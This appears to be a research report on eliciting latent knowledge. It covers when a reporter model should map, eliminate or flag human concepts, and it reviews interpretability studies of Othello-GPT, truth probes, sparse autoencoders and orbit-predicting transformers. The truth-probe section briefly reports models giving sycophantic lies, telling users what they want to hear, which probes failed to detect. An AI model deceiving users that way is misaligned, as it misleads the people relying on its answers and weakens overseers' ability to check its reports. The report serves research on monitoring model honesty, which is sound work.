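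Bishop and Stich object that Kitcher, too, never shows that this elaborate relation between words and things is the one that makes sentences true. The objection matters for Kitcher because he is defending the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true. But a reporter that can work out which of two things a guest means can say something useful about that thing, whatever the correct theory of reference is.

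### A rule based on costs

The cutoff seems to depend on what people will do with the answer, and decision theory can make this more precise. In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow analysed when a pattern-recognition machine should decline to classify a pattern. Roughly, it should decline when the expected loss from a wrong answer is greater than the loss from giving no answer. The following illustration extends this idea to three possible replies, with invented losses.

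- The reporter can identify the concept with something in the predictor's model and answer in the owner's terms. If the identification is wrong, the cost is 100, since the owner may lose the diamond.
- It can eliminate the concept by saying that nothing corresponds to it. If that is wrong, the cost is 10, because the owner stops asking about something real.
- It can say that the concept doesn't fit this case well and describe what it has found. This always costs 2, for the time the owner spends on a more complicated answer.

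Let *p* be the reporter's confidence that the identification is correct. The expected loss is 100 × (1 − *p*) for identifying the concept and 10 × *p* for eliminating it.

| Confidence | Identify | Eliminate | Say that the concept doesn't fit | Cheapest reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 9.9 | 2 | identify |
| 0.95 | 5 | 9.5 | 2 | say that it doesn't fit |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5 | 2 | say that it doesn't fit |
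| 0.10 | 90 | 1 | 2 | eliminate |

The expected loss is less than 2 for identifying the concept only when *p* is above 0.98, and for eliminating it only when *p* is below 0.2. Between those values, the reporter should say that the concept doesn't fit.

The middle range is wide because the third reply carries such a small penalty. If the penalty were 5, the reporter would identify the concept above 0.95 and eliminate it below 0.5. If the penalty were more than about 9.1, the reporter would never use the third reply, and would identify the concept above 0.91 and eliminate it below that. The penalty may also rise with use, because an owner who hears "the concept doesn't fit" every day will stop reading the explanation.

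The rule works only if the reporter's confidence is accurate. If 10% of its answers at 98% confidence are wrong, the average loss from identifying a concept is 10 instead of 2. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, engineers would need to check about 150 cases and find no errors, and those cases would have to resemble the ones the owner will ask about.

### When there may be no fact of the matter

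Stich's conclusion raises a problem for this rule. If it is neither true nor false that a seriously mistaken concept refers to something, then *p* is not the probability of anything, and the reporter can't be 95% sure that the concept refers or that it doesn't.

We can avoid this by calculating the cost of each reply directly from what the owner will do after hearing it. Suppose a thief has replaced half of the diamond's atoms with other carbon atoms, and the owner asks whether it is still the same diamond. We use the same invented costs as before for both of the owner's plans below.

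- The owner wants to sell it as a gemstone. After a "yes", the only risk is that the buyer's tests will turn up something wrong, which has a probability of 1%. The expected cost is 1, so a plain "yes" is better than an explanation that costs 2.
- The owner wants to lend it to a museum as the stone that a famous queen once wore. There is a 40% chance that the museum will find out about the atoms and reject it after the owner has promised it in public. The expected cost of "yes" is 40, so the reporter should explain what the thief did.

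These probabilities are about what a buyer and a museum will do, not whether this is really the same diamond, so the calculation works even if that question has no answer.

The reply doesn't settle the case of an owner who only wants to keep the queen's diamond, not sell or lend it. How much a wrong answer would matter then depends on whether a half-replaced diamond counts as the queen's, which is the question we were trying to avoid. The reporter can't calculate this until the owner decides. Arbital's default would help somewhat, since the owner could ask what was valuable about the original diamond and whether that has survived.

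Christiano and colleagues are hopeful that such cases won't matter much when the stakes are highest. They argue that if it has become unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, so the reporter's uncertainty would be enough of a warning and nobody would need a correct answer. This is convincing for disasters, but progress can also produce unclear cases. A patient whose implant restores lost speech also has a machine influencing their neurons, and would not want the reporter to treat that as an emergency.

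### How to word an elimination

Suppose the reporter has concluded that nothing corresponds to miasma, and someone asks, "Was there miasma in the ballroom?" A plain "no" is true in a sense, but it would also be the answer if miasma existed and the ballroom happened to be free of it, so the person may go on to ask about the kitchen. The problem is worse when the question takes miasma for granted. Anyone who answers "When did the miasma leave the ballroom?" with a time has accepted that it was there.

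The reply "The question assumes something false" avoids this, because it applies to every room. But on its own it leaves the person with less than they had before, since they had noticed a real pattern and still need to know what caused it. A better reply is, "There is no such thing as miasma. The guests caught the illness from each other."

"Partly" is the most ambiguous of the three, because people could take it to mean a small amount of miasma, miasma in half the room, or a moderate chance of miasma. It is useful only for concepts that survive in a changed form, and only if the reporter says which part survived.

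The wording should therefore depend on what the predictor's model contains.

| What the predictor's model contains | A suitable reply |
|---|---|
| The thing exists, but it is somewhere else | "No. The diamond is in the robber's pack." |
| Nothing corresponds to the concept, and something else explains the pattern | "There is no such thing as miasma. The guests caught the illness from each other." |
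| The word covers two things that have come apart | "The diamond is inside the walls, but the alarm is off." |
| The model has no information about the thing | "This model doesn't track the diamond, so you'll have to check some other way." |

A reporter trained only on "yes" and "no" labels has not been trained to give the last three replies. Christiano and colleagues describe a more forgiving way to grade answers, in which people compare each answer with an alternative and penalise it only if it is unambiguously worse. This would let a reporter say that someone had replaced parts of the chair. But it would also let the reporter say "partly" whenever people were unsure, so graders would need to treat a vague answer as worse than a specific one.

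### One line for each concept or one for each question

The penalties in the illustration are specific to the owner's question about the diamond, and other questions would have different ones. Suppose a doctor asks a reporter whether an unconscious patient is in pain, and it is unclear whether anything in the predictor's model corresponds to pain. The patient may suffer through an operation if the reporter wrongly says that nothing does, and gets an unnecessary drug if it wrongly identifies some signal as pain. Swapping the two penalties, so that a wrong elimination counts as 100 and a wrong identification as 10, moves the cutoffs to 0.8 and 0.02. At a confidence of 0.9, the reporter should answer the doctor in ordinary terms but tell the diamond's owner that the concept doesn't fit.

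This suggests drawing the line separately for each question, as Kitcher's and Rosaler's accounts would also allow. But people combine the answers they get. If a reporter says on Monday that miasma made the guests ill and on Tuesday that miasma doesn't exist, someone who hears both answers will be confused, and someone who hears only the first may spend money on perfuming the ballroom to prevent illness. If the reporter could choose a new meaning for each question, it could also go back to picking whatever interpretation makes people's answers true.

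A sensible compromise is to fix the bridge law, and the evidence for it, once for each concept. The reporter would then use the same description of the world in all its answers. What the owner is about to do would affect only whether the reporter puts that description in the owner's words and how much explanation it adds.

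## Results from trained neural networks

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) give the best-known argument for eliminating a concept on the basis of a neural network. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, they argue that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then there are no beliefs. They take no position on whether it does.

Here the concept is "believes that dogs have fur", and the reduced theory is common-sense psychology. Ramsey and colleagues focus on the part of it they call **propositional modularity**, which holds that beliefs are separate states, that each has a meaning, and that each can cause actions and other beliefs. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train isn't running, and either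 belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. According to common-sense psychology, there is a fact about which belief he used.

### Two networks that store facts about dogs and cats

Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It receives a coded sentence such as "Dogs have fur", and an output near 1 means "true". They trained it on 16 sentences until the output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for two sentences it hadn't been trained on, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

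No group of the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, can be identified as the belief that dogs have fur, because no group stores this one fact. The network has only 73 weights and biases, assuming each hidden and output unit has an adjustable bias, but many of them contribute to every answer. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the fact about dogs helped to produce some other answer.

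Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sentences plus a seventeenth. Its weights differ from Network A's in many places, and no single difference corresponds to the seventeenth fact. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but the researchers see nothing in common between their units and weights. Common-sense psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a group one can generalise about, but in network terms the group looks like an arbitrary list.

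They conclude in favour of elimination, comparing beliefs to caloric. They admit that philosophers have no general account of when a change of theory justifies elimination, so it remains a judgement call.

They also consider a second candidate for the belief, the pattern of values across Network A's hidden units, which is 21, 75, 73 and 12 when the input is "Dogs have fur". They object that people have beliefs for years without using them, whereas the pattern exists only while the sentence is at the input. The belief could instead be the network's lasting tendency to produce the pattern. But they can't see how one such tendency could be at work while another is idle, since all of them depend on the same weights.

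The reply about patterns matters less in the vault example. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes lasting beliefs, which a network would store in its weights, from active judgements, which would appear in its activations (the values its units take on a particular input). The vault's owner wants to know where the diamond is on this run. The owner could learn that from a pattern that exists only during the run, even if the weights contain no separate belief about diamonds.

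### Replies to the argument

The philosopher Andy Clark answered that we can tell which belief caused an action without finding a separate part for each belief. According to Stich, Clark's test is whether the person would still have acted without the belief. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would still have dialled without believing that cats have fur.

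Stich objects that the test fails when another belief could have led to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau used his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so the test gives the wrong result that the train belief did nothing. One could repair the test by keeping the hotel belief idle while removing the train belief. But that requires a variable for whether the hotel belief is in use, and Ramsey and colleagues question whether the network contains any such variable.

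Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, offer a counterexample. They built a network that stores several representations in the same units and connections, and argue that one can be active while the others are not. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, adds that one can insert or delete a single representation in this network. The example remains disputed, because a defender of the original argument can reply that whatever acts separately in such a network isn't really spread out.

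Egan's own objection doesn't depend on any particular network. Ramsey and colleagues infer that because no separate part of the network corresponds to a belief, the belief has no causal role. Egan points out that sciences at different levels seldom match so neatly. A geneticist can say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia even if the molecules that make up the gene have no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry. This seems right, and the glider in the Game of Life is similar, since it moves across the grid although the rules cover only cells.

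In *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology* (1995), Paul Smolensky disputes the claim that networks storing the same proposition have nothing in common. He argues that they share properties that can be stated mathematically in terms of their weights. For example, a network without hidden units multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "true" if the total is high enough. All such networks that answer "true" to "Dogs have fur" have weights on the same side of a flat boundary in the space of possible weights. This shared property may amount to no more than giving the same answer, though, and hidden units make the boundary much more complicated.

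The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another common reply, that these networks are too simple to explain even short-term memory, so their lack of beliefs may be weak evidence about people.

Ramsey and colleagues concede that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone found that such networks store facts separately in some hidden way. Later work on language models gives that possibility some support. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues changed one weight matrix in a language model, and the model then placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when they reworded the question. But in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that the layers where a fact seemed to be stored were not reliably the best ones to edit. So engineers can change facts more or less one at a time, but this doesn't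 establish that the model stores each fact in its own place.

Some AI systems are much closer to the common-sense picture of belief. A language agent is a program that uses a language model to act and keeps its observations, plans and goals as sentences in a memory file. Anyone can delete one sentence and leave the others. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many philosophical accounts of belief imply that such agents can have beliefs, partly because their designers made the sentences work the way beliefs do in the common-sense picture. It allows that the agents may not have beliefs under stricter accounts, which require an inner organisation like ours.

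### What would count as a belief in a language model

Chalmers thinks that concepts such as belief may need refining, which this report calls revision. A thermostat, for example, plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal, even if it has no beliefs. Chalmers calls such states generalised propositional attitudes and hopes the concept will let researchers avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds. The long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of an AI system's most relevant attitudes.

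Such a record would need more than a list of active concepts. The concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, a reporter can't determine whether the diamond is in the vault just from finding "diamond" and "vault" active in the predictor. Even a whole proposition isn't enough, because a system that represents "an earthquake will happen" could be predicting an earthquake or trying to cause one.

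*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for a belief-like representation in a language model. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** the representation is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it obeys logic and probability, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it.
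- **Uniformity:** one method of reading it works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

These requirements are close to the steps of the reduction procedure. Accuracy is agreement on cases, coherence is agreement on laws, uniformity requires a single bridge law, and changing the variable tests use. Herrmann and Levinstein say they would not find it helpful to attribute beliefs to a model in which nothing met the requirements. But they are less quick than Ramsey and colleagues to eliminate beliefs, because they think a model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense.

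Engineers can test their requirement of coherence on questions whose answers nobody knows. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to one. However, a representation of what most Westerners believe could also be fairly coherent, and it would agree with the truth on most of the settled facts that researchers can use as test questions. The guard's belief in the vault raises the same problem.

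### A wrong link in Othello

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on a board of 64 squares that starts with four discs. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from lists of moves, without showing it a board.

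The human concept is the state of a square, which can be black, white or empty. Li and colleagues looked for a corresponding variable using probes, small classifiers trained to read the state of each square from the network's activations. A **linear probe** only computes a weighted sum of the activations, while their nonlinear probes also had a hidden layer. The nonlinear probes did well and the linear ones did badly, so the network seemed to represent the board in a complicated form.

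In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tried a different link between human concepts and the network's variables. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and the rules are the same for each, so it only has to represent which discs belong to the player about to move. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". The probes were highly accurate by the fourth of the network's eight layers.

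Two later papers help put the scores in context. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts the original results for trained and untrained networks, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures the released network again with new probes.

| Network | Probe | Categories | Squares right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | nonlinear | black, white, empty | 73.8% | *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* |
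| Trained | nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.3% | *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* |
| Trained | linear | black, white, empty | 74.5% | *How High Is 0.6?* |
| Trained | nonlinear | black, white, empty | 89.2% | *How High Is 0.6?* |
| Trained | linear | mine, yours, empty | 98.6% | *How High Is 0.6?* |

A score of 74% may reflect almost no information about colour. Averaged over a full game, about 46% of the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73%.

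The linear probe failed because a disc's color depends on the product of two variables, and a linear probe can add variables but can't multiply them. For a square with a disc on it, let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *s* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when *m* × *s* is +1 and white when it is −1. The nonlinear probe can compute this product, so it was partly supplying a rule that the researchers had left out of the link.

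The corrected bridge law is that a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. Under this law we retain the concept of disc colour, since the network does track it. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have eliminated the concept because their bridge law was wrong.

### What the probes and interventions establish

A successful probe doesn't prove that a network uses the information the probe decodes. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't represent it.

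A probe's score also needs a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* compares the Othello probes with what one could predict about the board without working out which discs change colour. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" covers 92% of the distance between the stricter of two such baselines and the maximum, so it recovers most of the information that depends on those colour changes. If the maximum is 100%, that baseline is roughly 82%, so most of the probe's 98.6% accuracy could be achieved without that information.

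Interventions provide evidence that the network uses the information a probe finds. Li and colleagues changed the network's activations so that their probe read a different disc on one square, then checked which moves the network predicted. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.12 squares, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked even for boards that can't occur in a real game. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler method, adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations.

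Later work has mostly supported the corrected link. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes' accuracy rises from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last, and that they work even on a single-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* trained seven kinds of language model on the game and also concluded that they learn the board.

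How the network uses the board is less clear. The usual account is that it first updates the board and then works out the legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) found that short rules about the board describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well. For example, a neuron might be active when a certain square is empty and the next two along a diagonal are "yours" and "mine". Deleting neurons that match a pattern made the network much worse at predicting moves that depend on that pattern. So the network may represent the board accurately but find legal moves using many rules for particular arrangements rather than one general rule.

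Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish explanations that match only a network's outputs from those that also match the steps by which the network produces them. The official rules of Othello match the outputs of a well-trained network, but a long list of local patterns may describe its steps more accurately.

### Planets with and without a law of force

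Two studies of planetary motion reached very different results, partly because their networks had different designs. In *Discovering Physical Concepts with Neural Networks* (2020), Iten, Metger and colleagues gave a network the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and trained it to predict later directions. The network had to compress this input into two numbers, which it could update only by adding a fixed amount to each at every step.

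Their candidate variables were these two numbers, and the human concepts were the positions of Earth and Mars on their orbits around the Sun. Seen from Earth, Mars usually drifts one way across the stars but sometimes turns back. On the circular orbits that Iten and colleagues assumed, Earth moves about 6.9 degrees every week and Mars about 3.7, so each planet's angle around the Sun changes by a fixed amount, as the network's design required.

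Each of the two numbers was a weighted sum of these angles, so finding Earth's position requires solving a pair of simple equations. The network's predictions were typically within about 0.4% of a full circle. The verdict is retention, but Iten and colleagues had already chosen the number of variables and the form of the law. The result shows that a network can learn the sun-centred angles when its design favours them, but it doesn't show that any good predictor would.

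Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built much less into their network. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet and looked for the law its answers followed. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formulas that best fitted the network's answers looked nothing like this, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

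A network can predict positions very well and still be very bad at force because force depends on small differences between positions. Over three successive days, Earth's middle position is about 22,000 km from the midpoint of the other two, and this gap reveals the Sun's pull. Independent errors of 15,000 km in these positions, only a ten-thousandth of Earth's distance from the Sun, would produce a typical error of about 18,000 km in the gap.

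Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network learned heuristics for its task instead of Newtonian mechanics. The May 2026 proposal raised a concern about this sort of predictor. The network could still have an orderly account of the planets, since Kepler predicted their paths from ellipses without a law of force. The test used by Vafa and colleagues also depends on what the network learns from extra training, so it could miss a variable that this training doesn't use.

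In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues report that what a transformer learns about orbits depends on some fairly general design choices. Transformers that predicted positions as continuous numbers and trained on slightly noisy data learned to fit ellipses. When Liu and colleagues also restricted the networks to the most recent positions, they found variables inside them corresponding to Newton's forces. A network given a long stretch of an orbit can predict the next position by extending the curve, but this is harder with only the last few positions, so computing the force becomes more useful.

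So it seems fair to conclude that the network Vafa and colleagues trained has no usable law of force, but not that transformers in general lack one. The network's lack of such a law also wouldn't justify eliminating the concept of force, just as a burglary forecast with no variable for the diamond wouldn't justify eliminating diamonds.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. After further training to output the board, a network often gave a wrong board with the same legal moves as the right one. They take this as evidence that the network groups boards by their legal moves. This result can be reconciled with the success of the probes, because a network can represent every square and still rely mainly on a coarser summary when it learns a new task from a few examples.

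### Is truth one variable?

If a language model had one variable for whether a sentence is true, a reporter could read that variable instead of looking for a separate link for each concept. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, and the probes did well on their test data. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the data contained no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". In earlier work, they had added negated sentences, and accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had given the probes some training on other negations.

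In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation that resembles the correction in Othello. They found two directions in the activations of several language models. One separates true sentences from false ones whether or not they contain a negation. The other also separates them, but true and false sentences swap sides if they contain a negation.

Let *v* be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be +1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. The first direction follows *v* and the second follows *v* × *n*. The two are identical for plain sentences, so a probe trained only on plain sentences might learn to weight them equally. On negated sentences they have opposite signs and cancel, so the probe would do no better than chance. If it gave more weight to the second direction, it would get most negated sentences wrong.

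The second direction also has a natural meaning. It indicates whether the sentence would be true without the "not". "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so *v* × *n* is +1, the same as for "Paris is in France". Using both directions, Bürger and colleagues distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. This suggests that the first link was wrong and that we can keep the concept of truth.

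More varied tests give more mixed results. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares several kinds of truth, such as truths by definition, empirical facts and facts within a story, and several kinds of lying. Linear probes trained on one kind worked on most of the others. They failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and on cases where the instructions reversed the usual expectation of honesty. A probe trained on all kinds together still did well, so a general truth direction seems to exist. But changing the directions specific to one kind affected the models' outputs more than changing the general one.

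So the networks seem to have both general and special variables for truth. Whether to keep "true" as one concept depends partly on the test, since the probe results support keeping it and the intervention results support splitting it. Herrmann and Levinstein leave room for a compromise, since a more complicated method of reading beliefs could count as uniform if researchers knew in advance where to look for each kind of sentence. The failure on sycophantic lies is the most worrying result for the vault's owner, who wants to avoid a reporter that tells people what they want to hear.

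Interventions are also harder to interpret for truth than for a game. Changing a disc in Othello should change the legal moves in a way that anyone can calculate. Changing a model's belief about the world could affect its output in many ways, depending on its goal. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker. The usual test is to ask a model whether a statement is true, reverse the supposed truth variable and see whether the answer changes. This is evidence that the variable affects answers to such questions, but not that the model uses it for anything else.

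### Features that split or leave out cases

In the studies so far, researchers started with a human concept and looked for a variable, but they can also start with the network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes each of a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers call these directions features. They look at what makes each feature active and try to match it to a concept.

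How a human concept matches a model's features depends on the length of the feature list. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A longer list trained on the same model had three features in its place: one mostly for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This is called feature splitting, and it differs from the splitting of a concept such as memory.

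In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argue that even a very long list of features should not be expected to reach the model's basic concepts. They trained another autoencoder on the features, and it broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They suggest choosing the length of the list to suit the task.

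A feature can also seem to match a concept but miss some of its cases. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied features for the first letter of a word. One feature was active for words beginning with S, but not for "short", which had its own feature. They call this "feature absorption", because the feature for "short" had taken over the information that the word begins with S.

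The autoencoder's training encourages this, because a common method penalises the total activity of the features. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" as two directions at right angles, each with a length of 1.

- If the autoencoder uses a separate feature for each, both are active on "short", and the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2.
- If it uses one feature pointing halfway between them, that feature needs an activity of √2, or about 1.41, to give the same result.

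The second solution describes the activations equally well with a smaller penalty. The feature for S doesn't activate on "short", even though the model still represents the word's first letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and changing the size of the list or the strength of the penalty didn't remove it.

In the vault, one feature might be active whenever a diamond is on the pedestal, unless it is the Blue Star, which has its own feature. A reporter that relied on the general feature would then report a theft when the Blue Star was on the pedestal. Engineers could catch the mistake by training a linear probe on the full activations, which still contain the information. A split feature or a missing case is therefore not enough reason to revise or eliminate a concept, since the tool that produced the list of features may have caused it.

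### New words for machine concepts

Some of a model's variables may not correspond to any human concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so people will need new words for the machine concepts they want to learn and the human concepts they want to teach. A good new word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to say something precise.

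Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model stores each word as a list of numbers, and they train only the numbers for the new word, using examples of the behaviour it should stand for. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made the answers more varied.

These examples are modest because "length" and "variety" are already human concepts. They show that a new word can control a model, but not yet that people can use one to learn something unfamiliar. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues took a step in that direction in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) by asking models to describe what a new word meant. The researchers checked a description by putting it into a prompt in place of the word and seeing whether the model behaved the same way. Some descriptions passed even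 though they contained words that seem unrelated to the behaviour when a person reads them. So this test can confirm that a description works on the model even if people don't understand it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They think that attempts to explain networks through their mechanisms would otherwise be hopeless. Their conjecture is compatible with a need for new words, since people might first have to learn the concepts that the algorithms use. Ayonrinde proposes ways to teach such concepts in a companion paper.

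Chess offers some evidence that this is possible. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They showed positions illustrating these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, to four grandmasters. All four then did better on new positions involving the same concepts. With only four players and no comparison group, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice. But the same kind of test would suit the vault. Before relying on a new word in a reporter's answers, the owner should be able to use it to predict something correctly in a new case.
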